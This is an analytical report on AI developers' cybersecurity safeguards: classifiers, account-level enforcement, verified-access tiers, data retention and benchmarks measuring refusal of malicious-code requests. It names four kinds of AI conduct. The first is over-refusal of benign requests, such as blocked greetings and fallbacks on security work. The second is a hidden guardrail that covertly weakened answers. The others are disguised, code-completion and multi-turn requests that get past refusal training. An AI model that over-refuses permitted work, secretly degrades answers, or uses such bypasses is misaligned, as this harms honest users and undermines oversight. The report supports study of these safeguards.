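OpenAI's more recent documents emphasize blocking more. The misuse monitor on Astra blocks answers that the safety reasoner rates as high risk. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after GPT-6.2 came out in November, also lists blocking safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a help page current in late November, covers API models with a High or Critical rating. If a customer's activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily suspend access, and the customer's software then receives an error instead of an answer from an older model. Codex, OpenAI's agent, has different safeguards, so the tester could get different results from it than from another company's product built on the API.

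### Reviewing patterns and closing accounts

A request for one program may look like ordinary professional work, but it looks more suspicious if the same account has spent two weeks mapping the networks of unrelated companies and trying to break into them. OpenAI studied how its models could contribute to serious attacks and concluded that it could judge the risk better by looking at whole operations than at separate actions.

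For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI therefore kept a running record of risk for each account, with strikes for suspicious activity. Sessions that the safety reasoner flagged went through further automated analysis, and human reviewers examined certain high-risk cases. Users had to log in to reach the model's advanced cyber abilities. Anthropic also analyses patterns of misuse after the fact, though it has published less about how. On its Opus 5 models, it uses what it calls account trust signals to reduce mistaken blocks.

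This kind of review needs stored records and, in difficult cases, paid experts. It also raises a privacy problem, because the developer has to read customers' past requests. OpenAI has agreed not to retain some organisations' data, and for their API traffic it adds checks on individual requests, presumably because it has no records to review later. Review also comes late, so the user may already have the program by the time a pattern is clear. Someone who spreads the work over several accounts may never produce a clear pattern.

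OpenAI can respond to a pattern of activity on Astra by adding monitoring, applying stricter blocking to the account, asking the user to apply for trusted access or withdrawing the most advanced cyber abilities. In more serious cases, it suspends or bans the account. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement a coarse tool because the activities that attract attention include valuable defensive work.

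The problem is worse when a company builds a product on the API and thousands of its customers share one OpenAI account, because one customer's behaviour could lead to the whole company losing access. To avoid this, the company can attach a separate identifier to each customer's requests. OpenAI may then suspend only the customer concerned, after human review and warnings. The suspension lasts seven days, and the company can appeal if it needs access restored sooner. Banned users can come back under another name, so banning an account may not stop the user's activity.

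### Hidden and visible guardrails

Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026 with one guardrail that users couldn't see. If Anthropic's system detected a request about developing advanced language models, the model still answered, but Anthropic made the answer less useful without telling the user. The system card disclosed this, and Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The cybersecurity and biology guardrails were visible from the start.

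Anthropic changed course the next day, after an outcry. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) reproduced the statement from the company's developer account in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic said that visible safeguards take time to build because people can probe them, so they have to be robust. It said it could target hidden safeguards more narrowly, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives. It called this "the wrong tradeoff", apologised and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8.

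Anthropic's original reasoning has some merit. If every block produces a notice, someone can keep adjusting a request until they learn where the limit is. With a hidden guardrail, a person who gets a mediocre answer can't be sure whether the guardrail caused it or the model did poor work. Because this made the guardrail harder to probe, Anthropic could use a smaller safety margin and disrupt fewer honest users.

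The honest users it did disturb were worse off, however. A programmer who receives deliberately weakened code may spend days looking for her own error, or put the code into a product, whereas one who knows a request was blocked can use another tool or report the mistake. Hidden guardrails also make it hard for outsiders to test a developer's claim of "very few" false positives, because users can't report the ones they don't know about. This seems to me a decisive objection to hiding guardrails on code, since people build on the answers they get.

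Willison welcomed Anthropic's move to make the guardrail visible but wanted the company to drop the restriction altogether. Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, also objected to the restriction itself. Fortune (2026) quotes his argument that the company with the best model should be the one to stop using it for frontier AI work, while everyone else keeps access.

Anthropic has since begun charging customers for some requests that a classifier blocks before the model answers, as another way to discourage probing. The company says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It applies to biology, distillation and the development of advanced language models, where Anthropic reports its lowest false positive rates. Cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage remain free, which implies that the cybersecurity classifier has a higher false positive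 rate than the others.

### What remains when users download the weights

When someone runs downloaded weights privately, the developer's classifiers, fallback, usage review and account bans do not apply, and only the refusal training is certain to remain. A company that hosts an open-weight model for paying customers decides for itself whether to add filters and close accounts.

OpenAI's tests of its own closed models give some idea of what refusal training can do alone. The company switched off its production safeguards and gave the models a fixed set of cyber requests that other AI systems had written to get past refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0% of them, GPT-6 Sol 79.8% and Astra 91.5%. The smaller GPT-6 Luna refused 87.5%, though OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests too. The requests were designed to defeat earlier models,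 so GPT-5.6 Sol's score looks worse than it would in ordinary use.

Even a high refusal rate offers limited protection against someone who can keep trying. If each of ten independent attempts had a 91.5% chance of failing, all ten would fail only about 41% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, but when a model runs on a private computer, no one counts the attempts or closes the user's account for making too many.

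Refusal training also leaves much dual-use work unrestricted, because OpenAI relies on the outer layers to restrict it. When OpenAI removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol for Daybreak Blue customers, the model went from completing 5% of proof-of-concept exploit requests to completing 90%. A downloaded copy of a model trained the same way would probably write most such exploits for anyone who asked, without any bypass. It would still refuse most of the advanced requests that Sol refused even from Blue customers, at least until someone retrained it.

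## Legitimate work that gets blocked, and verified access

Most people who ask a coding model about security don't plan to attack anyone. Harmful requests are so rare that most blocked requests are harmless, as the earlier example of 100,000 requests showed. Catching more of the harmful ones barely reduces the share of blocks that are mistaken.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones.

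| | Requests | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 990 | 10 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 19,980 | 979,020 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 20,970 | 979,030 |

Only 990 of the 20,970 blocks (4.7%) are correct. Catching every harmful request would raise that share only to 4.8%. The 2% error rate matters much more because it applies to almost a million harmless requests. For half of the blocks to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in a thousand harmless requests.

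The errors also affect some programmers more than others. Someone writing a calendar app may never be blocked. But if 40,000 of the harmless requests are about security and all the wrong flags are on those, the classifier blocks half of those requests, even though its overall error rate is 2%.

In this example, the classifier blocks about twenty harmless requests for every harmful one. That may be justified if it stops a ransomware attack, but it is hard to justify if the harmful request was for something any security textbook explains.

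### The false refusal rate

CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests that Meta researchers published in 2024, introduced the *false refusal rate*. This is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses because it mistakes them for harmful ones. Refusal tests need a measure like this because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on malicious requests.

The share of harmless requests that get blocked is easy to confuse with the share of blocks that are wrong. In the invented example, a company could truthfully report either that its classifier blocks 2% of harmless requests or that 95% of the classifier's blocks are wrong.

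A test of the model alone would also miss any requests that a separate classifier blocks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports that the model very rarely refused harmless requests related to the company's usage policy, user wellbeing or bias. Complaints after the launch were mainly about the classifiers around the model.

Outsiders have tried to measure how often those classifiers block harmless requests. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* tested Fable 5's classifier on harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general academic exam for AI models, and counted how many it blocked, using Opus 4.8 as a comparison. Anthropic can change the classifier at any time without changing the model, so the results apply only to the time of the test. They also don't show how often the classifier blocks programmers, whose requests look very different from exam questions.

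*Claude's Benchmark Problems* covers tests closer to real work. Several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, a programming test, the fallback rate was 100%. When Fable 5 passes prompts to Opus 4.8, the score partly reflects the weaker model, so buyers can't use it to judge how well Fable 5 writes code.

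### Complaints from users

Security researchers objected to Fable 5's guardrails within days of its launch. Bai (2026), in *I guardrails di Claude Fable 5 fanno scattare falsi positivi*, quotes two of them. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force security team wrote that the model refused anything even loosely connected with cybersecurity, including reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, another experienced researcher, suspected that the classifier was just reacting to security vocabulary. Anthropic says its system distinguishes between kinds of request, but a classifier with a wide safety margin could look like a keyword filter to the people it blocks.

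The problem also affected people who weren't doing security work. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade to Opus 4.8, although Fable 5 answered it normally soon afterwards. The programmer Addy Osmani lost access to the stronger model while working on a statistics calculator for clinical trials. He thought the guardrails' purpose was reasonable and blamed their imprecision.

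Some of these blocks were deliberate, since Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Others are harder to explain. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) collected complaints about harmless messages being blocked. According to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, some users reported a fallback on their first message. Mike Famulare, who models diseases at the Gates Foundation, filed a bug report about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The classifiers check files and saved memories as well as the user's message, so a greeting could trigger a fallback if the project contains text about pathogens. That might explain some of the strangest cases, but nobody has confirmed it.

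*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, acknowledged that Fable 5 would block some benign requests at first. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". After a reported bypass that summer, Anthropic made a patch that added more false positives.

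Similar complaints predate Fable 5. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026) is a security practitioner's account of running into new guardrails in Claude Code in April, after the release of Opus 4.7. The request that triggered them concerned patterns in git, a widely used tool for tracking changes to code.

When it launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, OpenAI also warned that its safeguards might affect legitimate developers and security professionals while it adjusted its policies and classifiers. It did not estimate how many. At the time, OpenAI could reroute a whole account, so a mistaken flag could also affect unrelated programming. OpenAI now tells approved customers to contact support if its models unexpectedly block a clearly defensive request.

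These accounts show which kinds of work the guardrails interrupt, but they can't show how often, because people are much more likely to write about a block than about a request that worked.

### How often Fable 5 falls back

Published figures for Fable 5's fallbacks seem to differ by a factor of a hundred. At launch, Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Developments Today's *A powerful model lands with an immediate usability problem*, which retells a Fast Company article, attributes to Anthropic a figure of about 0.05% of queries.

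Anthropic's launch post supports only the first figure. That figure counts each session with at least one fallback once, no matter how many requests were flagged. It includes fallbacks that occurred because the classifiers detected cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities.

The two figures could both be correct. If sessions averaged 100 requests and each affected session had only one flagged request, flags in 5% of sessions would mean 0.05% of requests were flagged. Some coding sessions might be that long, but many chats are far shorter. "Under 5% of sessions" is the better-supported number because the launch post contains no figure for requests.

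A third figure, 0.03% of traffic, comes from Anthropic's estimate for the guardrail on developing advanced language models. It doesn't cover cybersecurity or biology.

Mistaken fallbacks must have occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions in Anthropic's early data, because the 5% figure counts both correct and mistaken fallbacks. That figure is an average across all users, so the share of sessions with a mistaken fallback could be much higher for a security analyst.

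Later comparisons depend on what Anthropic counts as a false positive. In its documentation for Fable 5.1, Anthropic defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", which might exclude harmless requests that fall within the deliberate safety margin. Elsewhere, Anthropic uses the term for any benign prompt that its classifiers block, including those in the margin. Fable 5.1 had fewer false positives by the narrower definition than Fable 5 did at launch, but its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

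### What verified access changes

Verified access reduces wrongful blocks by loosening restrictions for a group of users that contains few attackers. Suppose only one in 100,000 requests from approved users is harmful. Out of a million of their requests, the hypothetical classifier would block about ten harmful ones and about 20,000 harmless ones. Removing it for this group would let few additional attackers get help, as long as the developer's checks keep most attackers out. However, the few who get in could cause more damage because the model will help them with more dangerous work.

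OpenAI started its programme in February 2026 with this trade-off in mind. It expected capable models from many providers, including open-weight models, to become widely available soon, and wanted defenders to benefit first. It also set aside $10 million in API credits for security teams.

### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

Businesses, governments and individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Daybreak Blue. An employee can start a company's application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. Only organisations can apply for Daybreak Red, although OpenAI has made exceptions for some individuals.

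OpenAI may ask applicants about their identity, security skills, planned defensive work and the account they will use. It also considers their "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which probably favours someone who maintains widely used software over someone who wants to check a personal website. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

The benefits depend on the model as well as the tier.

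| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
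| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

An independent researcher with Blue access therefore gets fewer refusals only from older or less capable models. If she asks GPT-6.2 Sol for help, she faces the same safeguards as an unverified customer. This limitation is serious because the newer model may find flaws that the older ones miss.

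After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular users or projects, and in the Codex app the user must also turn it on before sending a request. This helps a company keep looser guardrails away from employees who don't need them, but an approved user can still get an ordinary refusal because one of these settings is off.

Even Daybreak Red doesn't remove every refusal. Customers can't resell their access or build it into a product for outside customers, though OpenAI has a separate partner programme for external services.

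### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program began in April 2026, alongside Opus 4.7. Before October, it had a single level of access and covered only Opus and Sonnet models, so it did not cover Fable 5 when that model launched in June. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with its cyber guardrails lifted, was available for security work only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for protecting critical software. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced plans to expand the verification programme.

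In October, Anthropic replaced the single level with three tiers and added Mythos models to all of them.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Work it covers | Responding to attacks, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and offensive tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques |
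| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, with delays because of demand | None |

Individuals need a paid plan and a government-issued photo ID, and Anthropic may ask them for a live selfie. Organisations also provide their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work. Organisations then confirm that they have certain security measures in place, which are stricter at higher tiers.

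If the hospital's penetration tester works for an outside company, that company should apply for Red Team Access itself. It can offer evidence such as a recognised testing accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without this evidence can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers, publishes information about its services and can document recent work.

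The firm then needs separate approval to serve clients. Under the usual arrangement, which Anthropic calls a managed service, the tester uses Claude and gives the hospital a finished report. The hospital never sends requests to the model or sees its raw answers. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications in about a week. Once the firm has both approvals, an administrator adds the tester to a separate workspace that has access to the programme.

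Through this process, Anthropic learns much more about the firm, but it still doesn't check the hospital's contract each time the tester asks for help. Anthropic asks in-house teams to confirm that someone with authority over a system approves every test in advance. From outside firms, it mainly asks for evidence of their credentials and past work. A qualified tester could still attack a server her contract doesn't cover, and Anthropic would have to rely on later monitoring to notice.

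No tier permits mass destruction of data, attacks that overload a service, extortion or physical damage. Anthropic also prohibits election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Guardrails in other fields, such as biology, still apply. Approved users may still have permitted security work blocked by mistake while Anthropic refines its classifiers.

An applicant who doesn't qualify for a higher tier can receive a lower one while the review continues. A rejected applicant can reapply in seven days with better evidence.

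### Independent and foreign researchers

Independent researchers get less from both programmes than large security teams do. Anthropic lets bug bounty hunters check whether a flaw is real, but doesn't let them develop offensive tools under the higher tier. Sole traders also have more difficulty qualifying under its rules for small testing firms, because a firm without other proof needs two certified testers. A sole trader could qualify without a second tester if their business has a recent public credit for finding a flaw.

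The restrictions are partly justified because an organisation can supervise its employees and may lose contracts if they misuse a model, while an individual may have much less to lose. But registered companies can be dishonest too, and independent researchers also find flaws that companies miss. Giving individuals a narrower tier is reasonable if they can move up by showing a good record. Neither company's help page describes a way to do this while staying independent.

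Verification can be quick for those who qualify. AppSec Santa (2026) reports that Anthropic's safeguards blocked a security researcher in the morning and the company approved him that afternoon under its earlier programme. This is one case, so it doesn't show how often applicants succeed.

Anthropic also weighs the legal environment applicants work in, so foreign researchers may be refused access even if their evidence is good. Its concern about compelled access is legitimate, because a court order could override even an honest company's promise to protect the model. But applicants can't easily challenge a decision when Anthropic doesn't say which countries it considers risky.

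Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible for Specialized Access, both in the US and abroad. Existing members of Project Glasswing move into this tier without new approval for current models. That saves them from repeating a long review, but it also gives companies Anthropic chose earlier an advantage over newcomers.

Developers' decisions about who gets access can affect competition as well as security. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models has joined talent, data and infrastructure as a source of advantage for security companies. If two firms have equally skilled testers and only one gets approval, the other may lose clients or move to another model. Published criteria reduce this problem, but the developers still make the final decision. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or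 withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

### Stored data

Verified users often have to let the AI developer keep records of particularly sensitive work. The record of a penetration tester's session, for example, may describe a hospital's weakest systems in detail, which would make it valuable to a thief.

Anthropic requires data retention for most participants so that it can detect misuse. It already had a rule to keep all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability for 30 days. Anthropic promises to log every time a person views this data, to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases, and not to train models on it. These measures reduce the risk, but the hospital must still trust Anthropic with its secrets.

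Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* also warns business customers that safety monitoring now comes close to potential government visibility into their data. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, some outside organisations declined to run their private test questions on Fable 5 because of the retention rule.

Anthropic exempts some organisations from data retention in its programme. It also plans to let eligible customers keep the data in cloud storage they control. That would address part of the objection, although many small firms may not qualify. OpenAI handles approval for Daybreak separately from agreements not to retain data. Customers with such an agreement must set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing to use GPT-6 Cyber.

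### Stolen and borrowed accounts

Identity checks show who applied for access, but someone else may use the account later. A criminal who steals a tester's login gets the looser guardrails without having to fool the reviewers.

Part of the danger comes from API keys, which work like passwords for software. Anyone who copies a key may be able to use it from another computer. Anthropic originally required organisations with Defense Access to replace their keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key works. It set 15 December 2026 as the last day this tier could use API keys. Workspaces with Red Team or Specialized Access already had to turn them off.

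The higher tiers also require phishing-resistant login checks, which stop a fake website from capturing everything needed to sign in. Organisations must provide the devices, control outbound network connections and carry out background checks on users. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber's API to approved network addresses, so a stolen key alone may not be enough to gain access.

These rules make theft harder, but some accounts still give looser guardrails to more people than need them. On Anthropic's Team plan, Defense Access applies to every user in the organisation, so a small company that wants to give it to only one security specialist has to move to a different plan.

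Borrowed access is harder to prevent because the approved user cooperates. Both companies forbid customers from passing access to outsiders without permission, and Anthropic can remove a firm that serves clients without approval. A login check can't detect an employee who runs a friend's request on her own computer. The developer has to examine what she asks the model to do, which is why Anthropic wants to retain the data.

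## How well refusals and filters hold up in tests

To test guardrails, researchers send a model harmful requests and count how many it refuses. Most published tests cover the model alone, without the classifiers and account reviews that surround a commercial product, so their scores measure only refusal training. A model that refuses only half of a test's requests may still be hard to misuse when paired with a good classifier.

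The thirteen prompt collections that Young and Moody reviewed appeared between July 2023 and October 2025. Developers have since replaced most of the models tested with them, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The scores therefore mostly describe older models, but they show which kinds of request tend to get past refusal training.

### Early tests of requests for malicious code

In *RMCBench*, Chen, Ning and colleagues (2024) built what they describe as the first test of whether models resist writing malicious code. They collected 392 malware-related projects from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and had GPT-3.5 summarise what the programs did. They checked the summaries by hand and turned them into 282 requests that describe a program in words. Another 191 requests contain a piece of real malware, and the model must fill in a missing part or translate the code into another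 programming language.

Eleven models released between 2022 and 2024 each received all 473 requests and refused 28.71% on average. Llama-2-13B, a fairly small open-weight model from Meta, had the highest refusal rate at 48.84%, while GPT-4 came sixth with 35.73%. The averages for each kind of request varied far more than that.

| Kind of request | Number of requests | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
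| Written request that uses openly malicious terms | 80 | 60.80% |
| Written request that only describes what the program does | 102 | 28.43% |
| Written request combined with a publicly known bypass | 100 | 36.18% |
| Complete a piece of malware | 100 | 15.36% |
| Translate a piece of malware | 91 | 7.29% |

In the first two rows, the models refused most requests that named an attack but fewer than a third of those that described one in neutral language. This suggests that they relied heavily on vocabulary to decide what to refuse.

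The third row is more surprising, because adding a bypass should have lowered the refusal rate but did so for only five of the eleven models. GPT-3.5 refused 22.55% of the neutral requests without a bypass and 4% with one, but GPT-4's refusal rate rose from 35.29% to 56%. The bypasses came from a public website, and many were written for ChatGPT. Developers may have trained later models to recognise them, which would make those models more likely to refuse a request that contains one.

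The last two rows matter most for coding agents, which usually work on existing files. GPT-4 refused 53.90% of the written requests but only 8.90% of those that came with malicious code. To judge a half-written program, a model must infer the program's purpose from the code, and these models either rarely did so or rarely refused when they did.

A year later, *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested bypasses more systematically. Its benchmark, MalwareBench, starts from 320 requests that security experts wrote by hand, covering purposes such as stealing information and destroying systems. The researchers sent 29 models each request directly and in eleven disguised versions based on published bypass methods, for a total of 3,520 disguised requests. According to the paper's summary, the models refused 60.93% of the direct requests and 39.92% of the disguised ones.

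Models built for programming refused 70.56% of direct requests, compared with 51.19% for general models. The gap was smaller for disguised requests, at 51.50% compared with 41.47%. Models also refused detailed requests more often than vague ones, perhaps because the details make the purpose clear.

Li and colleagues also graded the answers, from 0 for a refusal to 4 for complete and working malicious code. The grades are useful because a model can fail to refuse and still be no help. Some of the smallest models often answered with irrelevant text. OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, had the highest refusal rate on disguised requests, at 77.29%, and an average grade of 0.82. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with open weights, averaged 2.45. Reasoning ability improved the answers that models gave, but it did not by itself make them refuse.

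### Requests spread over a conversation

All of these requests arrive in a single message. *MoCHA* (Zhou, Wahed et al., 2025) examines users who divide a harmful task into steps that each seem harmless. A model that judges each message separately may find nothing to refuse, so models need to track what the steps would produce together.

Their collection covers thirteen kinds of malware, with 1,821 plain requests, 5,430 disguised ones and 3,601 conversations in which up to five requests lead towards a harmful program. A language model wrote nearly all of it. An automated step then checked whether the plain requests were malicious and removed only one. The researchers read more than a hundred samples themselves, along with every item in the two sets of 200 they used for testing.

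Average refusal rates ranged from 13.0% to 54.5% for closed models, which people could use only through the developer, and from 2.5% to 49.0% for open-weight models. Young and Moody report that splitting a task over several messages produced gaps of up to 54.1 percentage points, the largest being for a single mid-sized open-weight coding model.

More encouragingly, Zhou and colleagues trained some open-weight models further on 10,084 examples from their collection, and refusal rates rose by as much as 36%. The training also helped on other researchers' malicious requests, where the largest gain was 32.4%. One of the two test sets contained only logic bombs, which are programs that do damage when a set condition is met. The training data had none of these, so this was a sensible way to check that the models hadn't just memorised the kinds of request they saw.

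The trained models wrote ordinary code as well as before. The researchers measured this with two standard sets of programming exercises, which don't resemble security work, so a model that had begun refusing to help penetration testers would still pass them. It remains unclear whether this kind of training can teach a model to distinguish the hospital's tester from a criminal, or just makes it more likely to refuse both.

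### Models inside coding agents

JAWS-Bench, a 2025 test by Saha and colleagues that Young and Moody describe in their review, ran seven models as coding agents. Some tasks started with a written request and an empty folder. Others started with one unfinished malicious file, or with a malicious project of several files with one function missing.

When the agents started with an empty folder, they accepted 61% of the requests, and 27% of the attempts produced a program that ran from start to finish. The attacks succeeded in about 71% of the tasks with one unfinished file and 75% of those with a whole project. In the whole-project tasks, 32% of the results were ready to use without changes. Saha and colleagues also report that attacks succeeded about 1.6 times as often when the model was inside an agent as when it was prompted alone.

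The empty-folder tasks reuse 182 written requests from RMCBench, so the two tests can be roughly compared. The eleven older models refused about 43% of these requests, based on a weighted average across the two kinds of request. The newer models, working as agents, refused about 39%. This comparison shows no sign of progress, but agents may be more willing to comply than the same models in a chat, which would hide any improvement in the models themselves.

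Across these tests, refusal training generally worked best when a user stated a harmful purpose in one message, and less well when the model had to infer the purpose from code or earlier messages. Coding agents mostly face the second situation.

### Why the scores can't be compared or averaged

Young and Moody decided against combining all of these tests into one figure, such as the share of malicious requests that a typical model refuses, because the tests measure different things. Comparing a few of them shows how they differ.

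| Test | What the model receives | Who or what judges the answer | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMCBench | 473 requests for malicious code, some with malware attached | GPT-4 | 28.71% refused |
| MalwareBench | 3,520 disguised requests | Three language models, separately | 40.68% to 63.20% refused, depending on the judge |
| JAWS-Bench | 464 tasks for coding agents | Automated checks in four stages | 61% accepted in an empty folder; 71% and 75% success with existing code |
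| CIRCLE | 1,260 requests to run programs that use up a computer's resources | Records of what the programs did | 7.1% refused by OpenAI's o4-mini, 0.5% by GPT-4.1 |
| Scam2Prompt | 1,559 innocent-looking programming requests | Services that list malicious websites | 12.7% to 43.8% of answers contained malicious code |

The last two rows cover different dangers from the others. In CIRCLE, a program overloads the computer on which the model runs its own code, which harms the provider. In Scam2Prompt, the request mentions nothing harmful, but the model inserts a link to a scam site. Refusing would be wrong there, since an honest programmer would want the same code without the link.

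Even within one test, the overall refusal rate depends on the mix of requests. RMCBench's 28.71% combines a refusal rate of 40.36% on 282 written requests with a rate of 11.52% on 191 code-based ones. If the test had included only written requests, the same models would have looked considerably safer.

The models in RMCBench refused less often when they received code. In RedCode, a 2024 test of coding agents, they refused more often when a risky instruction came as code than when it came in ordinary language. Both findings could be correct, because RMCBench tests whether models will write malware, while RedCode mostly tests whether agents will carry out risky operations on a computer, such as deleting files.

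#### The judge matters as much as the model

Researchers usually have another language model decide which answers are refusals, because reading thousands of them by hand is tedious. Li and colleagues used three judges on the same answers. GPT-4o classified 45.05% of them as refusals, Llama 3.3 classified 40.68%, and GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper relative of GPT-4o, classified 63.20%. On the same answers from one coding model, GPT-4o found a refusal rate of 49.55% and Llama 3.3 found 13.66%.

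Three experts labelled 300 of the answers to check how reliable each judge was. GPT-4o's labels for whether an answer was a refusal matched theirs 89.67% of the time, compared with 87% for Llama 3.3 and 74% for GPT-4o-mini. The highest of the three refusal rates came from GPT-4o-mini, the least reliable judge.

This also makes the paper's headline result hard to interpret. Averaged over the three judges, the models refused 49.65% of the disguised requests, about ten points more than the 39.92% in the summary. The summary figure can't be the average of the two groups of models either, since both groups have higher refusal rates, so it must come from some other calculation. The data provide good evidence that disguises reduce refusals, but the reported drop of 21 points is not reliable.

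RMCBench used GPT-4 to label answers and checked 269 of the labels by hand. GPT-4 marked 65 of these answers as refusals, of which 60 really were, and it missed none. It was much worse with answers that were too garbled or incomplete to classify, and called most of them harmful. Those mistakes hardly affect the refusal rate, because neither garbled nor harmful answers count as refusals.

#### No measure of agreement

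People can also disagree about what counts as a refusal. If a model declines to write ransomware but explains how its encryption works and offers a harmless demonstration, one reader may call the response a refusal and another may call it help. If careful readers often disagree, a difference of a few points between two models' scores isn't meaningful.

Statisticians measure this with a quantity called kappa, which removes the agreement that would occur by luck. If *P*ₒ is the share of cases in which the readers agree and *P*ₑ is the share expected by chance, then

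κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ).

Suppose two readers each label 90% of answers as refusals. If they did so at random, they would agree 82% of the time, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they actually agree on 91% of the answers, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5. This means their agreement is only halfway between chance and perfect, even though the raw figure is high.

According to Young and Moody, none of the thirteen collections reports how often human labelers agreed with one another when labeling refusals. The RMCBench and MalwareBench researchers did compare their automated judges with human labels, but without agreement figures, the reliability of those labels is unknown.

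Kappa can also mislead. In *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody (2026) had five language models sort requests by type. On the MalwareBench requests, the models' average agreement was 0.989, but kappa was slightly below zero. Every request belonged to the same type, so the agreement expected by chance was also close to 1, which makes kappa unreliable. Future tests of models that refuse nearly everything would have the same problem, so they should report raw agreement alongside kappa.

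### Explaining malware and writing it

Young and Moody report that models refuse to explain malware more often than they refuse to write it, by 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points, but this finding still rests on their own unpublished benchmark. The range is so wide that it hardly describes a single phenomenon. The model with the smallest gap treats the two requests almost alike, while the one with the largest refuses nearly every request for an explanation but writes most of the programs.

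*Code as a Weapon* sorts requests by whether they call for a working program or for information, so it does not confirm the findings above. It drew 6,675 requests from eight of the public collections. Its five judges agreed well overall, with a kappa of 0.767, and labeled 4,748 requests as code and 1,923 as knowledge. An earlier version of the study used five different judges, and the two panels gave the same label to 94.45% of the 3,133 requests that appear in both versions.

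That is good evidence that the distinction is clear enough to use. The researchers didn't test whether any model would refuse the requests, however, so the result doesn't show how coding models respond. The gap could still be large, small or confined to a few models.

AdvBench, the oldest of the collections, contains 520 harmful requests on many subjects, and the early models that researchers tested refused nearly all of them when they were undisguised. Young and Moody classed 393 of those requests as asking for knowledge and only 123 as asking for code. Every request in RMCBench and MalwareBench asks for code, and models refused far fewer of those. This pattern fits the claimed gap between knowledge and code requests, but the collections also differ in their subjects and in the models tested, so it can't establish the cause.

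Mixing requests for code with requests for knowledge can also distort a score badly, as *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026), the earlier version of the study, argues at length. Suppose a model refuses 95% of requests for knowledge and 50% of requests for code. It would score 50% on RMCBench, about 84% on AdvBench, and about 78% on the part of CySecBench that Young and Moody sorted, where 702 of 1,820 requests ask for code. A company could truthfully publish any of these scores, but the two higher ones would mislead a customer who wants to know whether the model writes malware.

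### Refusals in 2026

Few independent tests have measured how current models respond to malicious coding requests. The best recent figures for trained refusal come from OpenAI's own test, in which the refusal rate rose from 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra. This looks like real improvement within OpenAI's models. But OpenAI chose the requests and hasn't tested other developers' models on them, so the figures can't be compared with those from the older benchmarks.

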